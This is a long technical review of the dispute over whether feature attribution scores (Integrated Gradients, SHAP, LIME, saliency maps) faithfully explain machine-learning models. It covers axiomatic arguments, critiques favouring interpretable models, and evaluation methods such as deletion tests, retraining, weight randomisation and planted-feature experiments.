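One prediction can receive four different sets of scores, all correctly calculated, which raises the question of what any of them is worth. Some researchers regard attributions as useful tools. Others think that scoring the parts of an input is the wrong way to understand a model, however carefully it is done. A third group says nobody can answer the question yet, because researchers have not agreed on what the scores should measure.

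### Attributions as working tools

Sundararajan and colleagues first looked for an experiment that would separate good attribution methods from bad ones. They considered randomly changing the pixels with the highest attributions and measuring how far the model's score for the class drops, but the score could drop just because the altered picture is unlike anything in the training data. They also considered drawing a box around the object in a photograph and measuring how much of the attribution falls inside it. A correct method would score badly on that test whenever the model relies on the background, as their model seemed to do with a butterfly photographed on a leaf. They could not think of a test that would separate errors caused by the altered data from errors of the model or of the attribution method.

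"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" starts from axioms, conditions that any sensible score should meet, and works out which methods meet them. The sensitivity axiom requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the model gives them different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. Plain gradients break this condition when the output saturates, so anyone who accepts sensitivity has to reject them.

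A further axiom gives a score of zero to any feature that the function ignores. Together with completeness, linearity and implementation invariance, it leaves only methods that add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, or that average over several such paths. Eric Friedman proved this in economics in 2004, for the problem of sharing a project's cost among the people who use it. Among single paths, only the straight line also satisfies symmetry. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof has the same structure. They concluded that LIME and DeepLIFT, whose scores have the same additive form as SHAP's, must break one of the conditions wherever their scores differ from the Shapley values.

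This argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on any dataset. Sarpong and Commey point out that "Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness" is a theorem about the method, so it stays true when the model or the benchmark changes. A critic of the scores has to say which condition to give up.

Lundberg and Lee also used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check their conditions against people's intuitions. Thirty people learned about a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. They divided the score of 2 between the two symptoms. In the Shapley calculation, the symptom added first raises the score by 5 and the second lowers it by 3, so each averages 1. Another 52 people divided $5 among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 quiz questions correctly and earned the money for the best score among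 them. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. People's answers agreed with SHAP much better than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

This is decent evidence that Shapley's way of sharing credit seems fair to people. But the participants knew the whole function in advance, unlike someone who needs an explanation of a neural network. The experiment did not test whether the scores would help such a person.

The axioms also don't settle which method to use, since those behind SHAP and those behind Integrated Gradients lead to different scores. Sarpong and Commey conclude that which method is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers. They count this as progress, because it turns a dispute about heatmaps into a decision that researchers can state and defend. Moshkovitz and colleagues, by contrast, list axiomatic claims without evidence as a pitfall in their checklist for explainability papers, because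 no experiment could refute such claims.

People who use attributions tend to value them for more practical reasons. Integrated Gradients takes little compute, and several other methods need only the model's outputs. All of them are post-hoc, so people can apply them to a finished model that was not designed to be explained. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) adds that a court may want an explanation of a model long after training.

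Attributions have also exposed faults that accuracy figures don't show. The most famous case is the newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers, but there are others. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they need. Most of the highlighted words made sense, such as "how many" for questions with numerical answers. But the network also treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, presumably because of an accident in its training data.

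In a chemistry network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given protein, researchers noticed that several atoms in the same molecule received identical attribution scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. The network could not distinguish those atoms because its architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

The inventors of the method chose these examples, and they do not report how often they looked at attributions and learned nothing or drew a wrong conclusion. They also acknowledge that their scores do not cover interactions between features or the logic the network applies to them.

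### Attribution as the wrong tool

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that better attribution methods would not solve the main problem. An attribution shows only which parts of an existing input the model responded to, so it can't extend our understanding far beyond the kinds of input we have already examined. Heatmaps for 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels would reveal little about how the classifier will treat a review of a campsite, or one that a chatbot wrote.

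Casper also questions whether attributions add anything on familiar inputs. He thinks a person could find the same things by running the model on a set of test examples and looking for what the inputs with the same output have in common, and he knew of no paper that had compared the two approaches. He is more hopeful about feature synthesis, which constructs new inputs that trigger a given behaviour and so isn't confined to a dataset. His doubts about attributions grew when he tested 16 methods and nearly all did worse than a blank heatmap at marking a planted trigger.

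Casper seems at least partly right about the newsgroup classifier. "Posting" was so strongly tied to the atheism class that a simple table of words against the model's outputs would probably have exposed the shortcut without LIME. His argument fits the chemistry network less well, because the clue there was a pattern of identical scores within one molecule, which a list of the network's predictions for whole molecules would probably not have contained. He also allows one exception. Ziegler and colleagues found in 2022 that scores on individual tokens helped people write inputs that fooled a language classifier, although this took a lot of labour and only explored inputs close to existing examples.

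Casper objects to one family of explanations, but Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects the whole practice of building a model that nobody understands and then explaining it with something else. For decisions such as bail or medical treatment, she wants models that are interpretable by design. Their builders restrict each model's form, for example to a few rules, so that a person can follow its actual calculation.

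Rudin argues that explanations "must be wrong" about the model in some cases, because an explanation that matched everything the model computes would be the model, and we would not need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases. If users cannot tell which cases those are, they can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

Rudin also argues that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model calculates them. She gives the example of a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again from their age and criminal history. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a second model could imitate its predictions fairly well with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", even though the first model doesn't use race. She believes that the news organisation ProPublica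 made a similar mistake in 2016, when it fitted a linear model that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in American courts, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

The fidelity argument is strongest against surrogate models, which are built to imitate the whole black box. It is weaker against a narrow claim about one prediction. For example, the claim that deleting "family" from a particular review lowers the output by 0.1 can be exactly true even though it leaves out almost everything about the classifier.

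Rudin also objects that narrow claims may leave out the part that matters. A saliency map shows which part of an image the network is using, but not how it is using it. She gives the example of a photograph of a husky for which the heatmap of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the one for "transverse flute". Researchers often publish only the map for the correct class, which hides the problem.

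She also argues that black boxes are often unnecessary. She calls it a myth that a more accurate model has to be harder to understand, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms she compared differed by at most 1% in performance. Much larger gains came from understanding the results well enough to find and fix mistakes in the data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest whose entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. An interpretable model won a prize and performed as well as the black boxes.

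Her best-known example replaces COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with three rules. The rules predict an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

For everybody else they predict no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. An algorithm called CORELS found the rules by searching for the list f that minimises

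(share of training examples misclassified by f) + λ × (number of rules in f).

The constant λ sets the penalty for complexity. At λ = 0.01, a new rule must correct the predictions for at least 1% of the training examples to be added. Finding the best set of rules is hard in general, and Rudin admits that interpretable models can take far more effort and expertise to build than black boxes. She thinks the effort is worth it when a mistake could keep someone in prison. COMPAS forms have 130 entries per person, so if 1% of entries were mistyped, more than half of the forms would contain a mistake.

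Rudin uses the "Rashomon set" argument to explain why accurate simple models should exist. A finite dataset usually allows many models that are nearly as accurate as the best one but make different predictions. If that set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. She presents this as a conjecture, supported by the observation that very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data. The hotel reviews fit this pattern, since logistic regression was almost as accurate as BERT. It is much less clear whether the pattern holds for tasks such as translation or open-ended conversation.

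For images, where a short list of rules makes no sense, she describes a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those in training images of that species. The label comes from a weighted sum of these similarities, so the explanation is part of the calculation. The network was about as accurate as the black-box networks it was built from.

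One of Rudin's examples supports the case for attributions. A neural network for reading chest x-rays had picked up on the word "portable", which identified the type of x-ray machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. Rudin writes that an interpretable model would have revealed this, and that even an explained black box would have, which is close to what users of attributions claim for them.

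#### Replies to the case for interpretable models

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, answers the fidelity argument. Oh argues that scientists learn a great deal from models they know are partly false, so long as they keep track of the simplifications and test what follows from them. Oh adds that an interpretable model also simplifies the world, and if its imperfect fit to the world is acceptable, then so is an explanation's imperfect fit to a complex model.

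His main example is a study of pancreas tissue by Klein and colleagues (2024). They trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes and used attribution and attention maps to see which structures mattered. The maps highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin. The researchers then measured the distances and found that fat cells were significantly closer to the islets in patients with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass.

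Attributions are well suited to their role in this example, which is to supply hypotheses that somebody then checks by other means. The example doesn't show that the maps were faithful to the network, because the check was on the tissue. It also can't show that the maps were necessary, because nobody had searched the same slides without them. Oh acknowledges that he relies on a single case, leaves out generative models, and has no measure of how much simplification is too much.

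Another reply is that calling a method inherently interpretable is only a claim, which needs checking like any other. Jacovi and Goldberg argued this, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* repeats it. The sparrow network's similarity scores do determine its answer, but a person may still misread why the network scored two patches as similar.

The most common reply is that many modern systems have no interpretable version. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models where feasible, but say that none are known for large language models and many other systems, which often leaves post-hoc methods as the only option. Rudin is a co-author of the paper, so the two sides agree on this point. Hase and Shen had earlier called the work on interpretable models promising, but doubted that it would influence how developers build the highest-performing systems.

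*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) presents the view of those who favour interpretable design. They argue that although companies care mostly about predictive performance, researchers need not, because companies that check little else may face problems later and the law may eventually require real explanations. They also think the good intentions behind post-hoc methods matter little if nobody can guarantee that the explanations are faithful.

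The claim that no such language models exist has since weakened. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts existing designs under five principles, though it also lists five open challenges. The most ambitious attempt is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model built by Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, who work at the company, describe it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

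Steerling-8B's developers first labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with some 33,000 concepts that people can recognise. They then inserted a layer through which every prediction has to pass. The layer splits the score of each possible next word into an exact sum of contributions from these concepts and an unlabelled remainder. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller training runs, the loss in performance stayed small and did not grow with scale.

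So interpretable design can have only modest drawbacks for a language model of this size. But readers can interpret only the labelled part of the sum, and Madsen and colleagues are reporting on their own product. The model also has only 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest models, so they can only extrapolate to those.

Steerling-8B also produces feature attributions. During training, its developers replace random words with a mask token and have the model fill them in. The model learns what a missing word looks like, so masking a word later doesn't produce the unfamiliar inputs that cause problems for other methods. Madsen and colleagues object to attribution scores only when people add them to a model after training, because nobody trained the model to make those scores a valid description of its workings.

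### A question that nobody has defined

Hase and Shen noticed that papers on feature importance rarely specify what they are explaining, and they distinguish three possibilities. A score could describe one trained model with fixed weights, the models that a training procedure tends to produce from a dataset, or the task itself, meaning how useful the feature is for solving it at all.

People with different aims can correctly assign different importance to the same words. Suppose that "my" and "family" always occur together in fake hotel reviews, and that one trained classifier happens to rely on "my" and ignore "family". Someone who wants to fool this classifier needs to know that "family" has no effect. A researcher studying the training procedure would give both words some importance, because retraining with a different random starting point might produce a classifier that relies on "family"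 instead. A linguist who wants to know how fake reviews differ from genuine ones would call the two words equally informative.

They would also need different experiments. The person who wants to fool the classifier can edit reviews and rerun it, but the researcher studying the training procedure has to train many classifiers. Hase and Shen say that the field has no agreed set of tests for each purpose, and that it is hard to find more than a couple of papers with directly comparable results on any one question. They say this is why the research accumulates so slowly. They add that researchers in machine learning, language processing and computer vision often fail to cite nearly identical work in each other's fields.

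They also give an example of a mistake caused by a vague goal. Several papers propose that an explanation should change little when the input changes slightly. But if the model itself reacts sharply to small changes, a faithful explanation should show that, and hiding it puts plausibility ahead of faithfulness.

Moshkovitz and colleagues make the most developed version of this case. They argue that researchers should have settled what the methods are for before inventing them. Only 11% of the papers in their survey formally defined the goal. LIME, for example, needs a setting for neighbourhood size, but nobody has specified what aspect of an explanation this setting should control. Counterfactual explanations do better because they have a definite aim, which is to find the smallest change to an input that would alter the prediction.

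Once researchers have a definition, Moshkovitz and colleagues want them to name the properties an explanation needs for its purpose. Faithfulness is usually one, but a faithful explanation may still be useless. For example, a heatmap of a mammogram can correctly mark a lesion that the radiologist had already found without helping with the diagnosis or the choice of what to do next. Researchers should then test whether people do better at a specific task with the explanation. Because such studies are expensive, automatic scores can replace them, but only after someone has shown that the scores track human performance on that task. Finally, researchers should specify what a user may change in response to the explanation and who has the authority to change it.

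Moshkovitz and colleagues consider three objections. One is that the field is too young for foundations, because many existing methods are broken and it would be better to discard them and try new ones. They reply that this takes too narrow a view of foundations, by which they mean clear goals and rigorous tests for judging future methods, rather than theorems about the present ones.

Others would object that quick, informal methods already help practitioners, while foundational work may take years to become useful. The paper calls this view short-sighted because a solid theory would save more effort by preventing dead ends than any series of small improvements would. That is a prediction, and the paper's own survey partly supports the objection, since most respondents found explanations helpful without such a theory. But the paper also cites earlier work in which data scientists were enthusiastic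 about explanations they had misunderstood.

The last objection to putting foundations first is that deep learning's practical methods came long before the theory that explains them, and explainability could develop the same way. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning always had a clear measure of success, accuracy on shared benchmarks, which let people tell which methods worked even when they didn't know why. They argue that explainability has no such measure and that more methods would add to the confusion. This is their best answer, because anyone can check its premise. If researchers agreed on a test of usefulness and newer methods kept scoring higher on it, the comparison with deep learning would hold and the case for foundations first would be much weaker.

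Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, also think the field needs evaluation rather than new methods, but they would judge a piece of interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible outside the field, such as retraining a model or overruling its advice. They ask how precisely the researchers describe the action and how much evidence there is that it works. A new technique should also beat the ordinary alternatives, such as rewording a prompt or training the model further.

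Their definition counts only decisions that people would not have made without the insight, so testing it requires a no-explanation control.

Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system would pass a practical test of this kind, although all its heatmaps are false. Orgad and colleagues believe that success in real applications is evidence that an insight reflects genuine model behaviour. It is some evidence, but anyone who needs the explanation to be true still needs a direct test of faithfulness.

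### The cruxes

Much of the disagreement is about whether the scores accurately describe the model. The axioms guarantee that scores add up or treat equal features equally, but not that the model depends on a high-scoring word in the sense a user has in mind. Rudin expects explanations of black boxes to misdescribe the model at least some of the time. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that the usual checks, such as scrambling the model's weights, altering the input or retraining without the top features, rest on different ideas of faithfulness. A method can pass one and fail another, so any judgment of a method's faithfulness should state which check was used.

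More fundamentally, the disagreement depends on whether attributions can answer questions about behaviour even in principle, such as whether the output would change if a word were different, or how the model will treat an unfamiliar kind of input. If a list of scores for one input can't contain the answer, more computation or a better baseline won't help, and Casper is right that people need another kind of tool. The impossibility theorems for complete and linear methods bear directly on this question. A defender of attributions could accept the theorems and still use the scores to form guesses, provided somebody then tests the guesses on the model.

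The remaining question is whether attributions help people predict what a model will do, change its output, find its faults, or make better decisions with its advice. Evidence about one of these abilities doesn't settle the others. A developer might spot a shortcut in a heatmap and still be unable to guess the model's next answer, and a doctor might predict the model well without diagnosing patients any better. The comparison group also matters. Users of attributions would accept a comparison with people who see no explanation, but Casper's argument implies a harder test, against people who spend the same time looking through the model's outputs on ordinary examples.

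## Do the scores reflect what the model uses?

Nobody has a list of correct scores to check an attribution against. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already knew which inputs mattered to a network would not need a method to estimate their importance.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trace the difficulty to an easily skipped step: justifying the claim that a score measures "importance". A gradient is a rate of change and a Shapley value is a share of a game's winnings. Both are correct as mathematics, but that doesn't show that either measures importance, and neither does a good-looking heatmap. The SmoothGrad paper, for example, presented its cleaner heatmaps as an improvement on plain gradients, although it is not clear that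 an accurate heatmap would be clean.

Researchers have looked for tests that a true explanation should pass. They delete the highest-scoring features and see how the prediction changes, scramble the model's weights and see whether the heatmap changes, or train a model that has to rely on a feature they chose and see whether that feature scores highly.

### Deleting the highest-scoring features

For images, the tester replaces the highest-scoring pixels first, a few at a time, with grey or with a blurred copy of the picture, and plots the probability of the original class after each step. If the scores are good, this deletion curve should drop early, so the area under it should be small. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a large area under it is good. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion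 area from the insertion area and describes a way to optimise attributions for the difference. A method optimised this way should do well on the test, so its score is meaningful only to the extent that the test measures what the model uses.

The equivalents for text are comprehensiveness, which is how far the predicted probability falls when the highlighted words are removed, and sufficiency, which is how little it falls when only those words are kept.

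Yeh and colleagues proposed a more general measure called infidelity, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets out in these terms:

infidelity = E[ (Σᵢ φᵢIᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])² ].

Here I is a random change to the input. The sum is the change in output that the scores predict, and the square bracket is the actual change. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better. The tester must choose which changes to average over.

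That decision can reverse the result. Take the capped function f = min(1, x₁ + 2·x₂) at the input (1, 1), where x₁ stands for "My" and x₂ for "family". Suppose one test deletes one of the two words and another deletes the first word, the second word or both, with each option in a test being equally likely.

| Scores for "My" and "family" | Infidelity, one word deleted | Infidelity, one word or both deleted |
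|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), from occlusion | 0 | 0.33 |
| (1/3, 1/3), from LIME with one choice of weights | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| (1/2, 1/2), from Shapley values | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| (1/3, 2/3), from Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | 0.19 |

Occlusion is perfect on single deletions, because its scores predict no change and removing either word alone changes nothing. It comes last when the test includes deleting both words, because the output then falls from 1 to 0. Zhou and colleagues object to deletion curves on similar grounds. If either of two features is enough to produce the prediction, the one removed first looks useless because the other still produces it.

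A deletion score should come with a statement of which changes the tester made and a reason to think users care about them. Scores that are accurate about single deletions suit a person who plans to reword a review one word at a time, but they would mislead someone who wants to know whether the model depends on a pair of words.

### Unfamiliar inputs, and retraining as a remedy

Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted deletion tests because altered pictures are unlike the training data. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect with ResNet-50, a standard image network that classified 76.68% of ImageNet test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained the same kind of network from scratch on images with 90% of the pixels replaced, and it reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most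 of the useful information, so most of the fall occurred because the altered images were unlike the training data.

Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute attributions for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks on the altered images, five for each setting, and record their average test accuracy.
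4. Compare the fall in accuracy with the fall after deleting pixels at random.

They first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones at the top, and deleted them from the top down. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which wrongly suggested that the ranking was good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative features, 75% of the total, were gone.

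On three large image collections, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network) were no better than random deletion. Classic SmoothGrad, which averages noisy estimates, did worse than a single estimate. Squaring the estimates before averaging them, or taking their variance (VarGrad), did far better than random deletion.

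ROAR takes a lot of computation, and it tests a retrained network instead of the one whose predictions the scores were meant to explain. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that relies only on feature x₁ when x₂ would serve equally well. An attribution that assigns all the importance to x₁ is correct, but after x₁ is removed the new model learns to use x₂ and loses no accuracy, so the correct attribution fails the test. Hooker and colleagues accept that redundancy can hide a good ranking, and they test at several levels of deletion partly to catch the point at which the last redundant feature is removed.

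In Hase and Shen's terms, ROAR gives more evidence about the data and the training procedure than about one trained model. If accuracy falls more than it does after random deletion, that is good evidence that the deleted features were informative. A smaller fall is harder to interpret. Retraining is also impossible without access to the model's training, which users of commercial systems usually lack.

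Other repairs keep the original model and try to make the deletions fairer. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites earlier work in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the colour or pattern that replaced the deleted pixels. In language models, some methods concentrate their scores on a few tokens and others spread them widely, so the same procedure removes different amounts of text depending on the method. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes correcting for the expected loss of information. The corrected curves also help to show whether a method finds a small set of tokens that is enough for the answer or covers the evidence more broadly.

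### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on the model they are supposed to explain, which is a weaker requirement than accuracy. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In another check, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. For example, if a network trained on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses produced the same heatmaps as one trained on the true diagnoses, the heatmaps could not be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

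Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their heatmaps hardly changed even when all the model's weights were random. These heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks outlines in a picture without a model or training data.

After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of a network, the Integrated Gradients and gradient × input heatmaps for a photograph of a junco still showed the bird's outline, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their scores stayed similar. When they ranked the pixels with the plus and minus signs kept, the correlation with the original ranking dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, so the bird's shape appears in the heatmap whatever the gradient is. A person who looked only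 at the heatmaps could easily mistake the random network's for an explanation.

#### Criticism of the check

Many researchers then used the check to discard methods, and others objected that a method can fail it for reasons unrelated to the model, such as the test settings. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, the heatmaps highlighted the right object and looked different from a random network's, and guided backpropagation passed the check. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that results also vary with how the tester randomises the weights.

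Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) noted in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly on the randomisation check but clearly beat plain gradients, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients on a deletion test that replaced patches of the image with blurred versions. Binder and colleagues found two reasons to distrust the randomisation check.

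The first is that it rewards noise. Testers often compare heatmaps with SSIM, a similarity measure for images, and want the similarity to be low. One factor in SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance between corresponding patches of the two heatmaps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. When the heatmaps are unrelated noise the covariance is zero, and the whole factor is close to zero. A method that ignored the model and drew random dots would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in networks of this kind resemble noise, which may be part of the reason they do so well.

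The other reason is that random upper layers don't erase what the lower layers do. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of the image network VGG-16 and randomised the rest. LRP still marked the faces, hats and golf balls, and left the grass and the surface of a lake unmarked. They argue that this is correct, because if the lower layers don't respond to the grass, nothing above them can, so a faithful heatmap has to leave the grass blank however random the upper layers are. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip over layers, the network's outputs after they randomised a layer were clearly correlated with its original outputs, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar too.

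A method that ignores the model is still flawed, and Binder and colleagues agree that good heatmaps should depend on the weights. The check can detect such a method, but it can't rank the others. To rank them, a tester would have to compare how much the heatmap changed with how much the network's behaviour changed, using a measure on which noise can't score well.

### Planting the answer

Zhou and colleagues changed the data so that they knew what the model used. They collected photographs of easily confused bird species, such as the common tern and Forster's tern, and gave each photograph one of two labels at random. Then they altered every photograph with one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark, and left the others unchanged. Because the bird no longer helps predict the label, a network that ignores the watermark can't do better than chance on average. More generally, if the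 tester keeps each original label with probability r and flips it otherwise, a model that doesn't use the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). A model that clearly exceeds this limit must be using the alteration.

Earlier planted tests had overlooked this step. In one, dogs and birds appeared against different backgrounds, and the researchers assumed that the background was the correct attribution. Zhou and colleagues found that a network could do well on that dataset using only the animals, so there was no single correct attribution.

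In one study, researchers trained 100 networks on images with five kinds of alteration (a watermark, blurring, noise, and changes to brightness or hue), and 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these networks, nearly all of the attribution should have fallen inside the altered region. None of the five attribution methods tested did this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution inside regions that covered 40% of the image. A random heatmap would have put 40% there.

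The methods often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although the network used both. If the network labels a photograph "tern A" because the corner has no watermark, the heatmap may highlight the bird instead. SHAP also scored conspicuous watermarks higher than faint ones, although people need most help with the faint ones.

Attention did no better on text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The classifier reached over 97% accuracy, which was only possible by using the articles. Articles were 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review were informative. Over 11 training runs, attention to those articles averaged 15.9% with a standard deviation of 25.7 points, so a heatmap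 from one run does little to predict the heatmap from another.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before anyone relies on an attribution method. The developer trains a model that must use a known feature, then checks whether the method highlights it. In this test, "faithful" means that the method found this kind of feature in this kind of model. The result may not carry over to subtler features, or to models that combine many weak clues. But a model that relies entirely on one region should be an easy case, so a method that misses that region gives little reason for confidence in harder cases.

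#### The blank-map comparison

Casper and his co-authors tested 16 methods on a trojaned network, which is trained to give a chosen answer whenever a particular trigger appears in the picture. They scaled each method's heatmap to between −1 and 1 and measured its average pixel-by-pixel distance from an ideal heatmap, which had the value 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else. Most of the methods usually beat an edge detector, but only one, a fairly simple method that Zeiler and Fergus had published about ten years earlier, consistently beat a blank heatmap of zeros.

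Doing worse than a blank heatmap sounds worse than it is, as Casper says himself. A heatmap can show people where to look without matching the trigger exactly. Suppose the trigger fills 5% of the picture, and a method scores the trigger 1 and everything else 0.1. The method's average error is 0.095, compared with 0.05 for a blank heatmap, although anybody could spot the trigger in the method's heatmap. Casper adds that a blank heatmap is still a weak baseline, because a method that marked one pixel of the trigger and left the rest at zero would beat it. His result is good evidence that these methods scatter their scores, but weaker evidence that people can't use them.

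### Features that stand out and features that cancel noise

Planted watermarks are easy to see, which may make the methods look better than they are. In the best-known success of this kind, LRP heatmaps from Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. The classifier had learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a horse. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether the heatmaps would have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not relied on it.

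The experiment used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs to make three training sets. In one, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the network could use the watermark as a shortcut. In another, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it carried no information. The third had no watermarks. The network trained with the shortcut relied on it. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random dog above a random cat, was 0.92 on pictures watermarked in the same proportions as its training set and 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was uninformative.

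The heatmaps barely reflected whether the watermark had been a shortcut or uninformative during training. For all five methods and all three kinds of network, the watermarked area got about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's presence in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in its importance, while its role in training explained 2% to 3%. An edge detector and the picture's raw brightness gave similar results.

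Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures contained the same information and the networks performed about as well. But two of the methods, Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark, and Integrated Gradients did so for two of the three kinds of network. Their scores evidently depended on how large the pixel values were. This is plausible because these methods multiply by the input, which is also why the junco's outline remained visible when the network was random.

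This is strong evidence against treating a highlighted watermark as proof of a shortcut, but it is less conclusive about faithfulness. A network trained without watermarks may still react to them. The AUROC of the one in this study fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on the test set in which watermarks appeared mostly with dogs, so some of the importance assigned to watermarks may have been accurate. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values, which discarded the signs, and signs had changed the result for Integrated Gradients in the sanity checks. They tested only one type of convolutional network, with default settings, and no language models. They admit that they did not control the information in the animals themselves. Still, the methods hardly distinguished a network that had learned the shortcut from one that had not, which is what a person looking for shortcuts needs them to do.

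#### Suppressor variables

A suppressor is a feature that has no statistical association with the label but helps a model cancel noise in another feature. Suppose the first input is the signal plus noise, x₁ = s + n, the second input is the noise alone, x₂ = n, and the label depends only on s. The best model is f = x₁ − x₂, which recovers s exactly. If s = 1 and n = 3, the inputs are 4 and 3 and the output is 1. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give x₁ a score of 4 and x₂ a score of −3.

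The score of −3 is faithful because the model does use x₂. But a doctor who took a large score to mean that x₂ is associated with the disease would be wrong, since x₂ alone cannot predict anything. Clark and colleagues give the example of a model of reoffending risk that uses race only to remove the effect of race from its predictions. Someone who saw a large score for race could conclude that the model discriminates, and make it less fair by deleting the feature.

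Deletion tests favour this kind of score. Setting x₂ to zero moves the output from 1 to 4, so the test counts x₂ as important, and a method that ignored suppressors would do worse. Clark and colleagues conclude that such tests are the wrong way to judge a method meant for finding shortcuts. I would limit that conclusion to cases where the aim is to learn what predicts the label, because the tests are reasonable for learning what the model uses.

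### Robustness

Many researchers also expect an attribution to be robust, meaning that similar inputs get similar scores, although Hase and Shen object that this can conflict with faithfulness. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking Robustness* that an unstable network can easily make the attribution method look unstable in tests. They added noise of at most 0.05 per pixel to an image, and the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With a limit of 0.06, it misclassified 85%. If the heatmaps also changed, the cause could be the network rather than the attribution method.

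They therefore count two inputs as similar only if the network gives them the same class and nearly the same logit, and they train an image generator to produce such inputs. They tested the measure on handwritten digits, small photographs and chest x-rays, using a well-trained and a badly trained network for each. Older measures ranked the methods differently for the two networks. For example, one placed Integrated Gradients last for the well-trained network on photographs and fourth for the badly trained one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks, which suggests that it depends less on the quality of the network.

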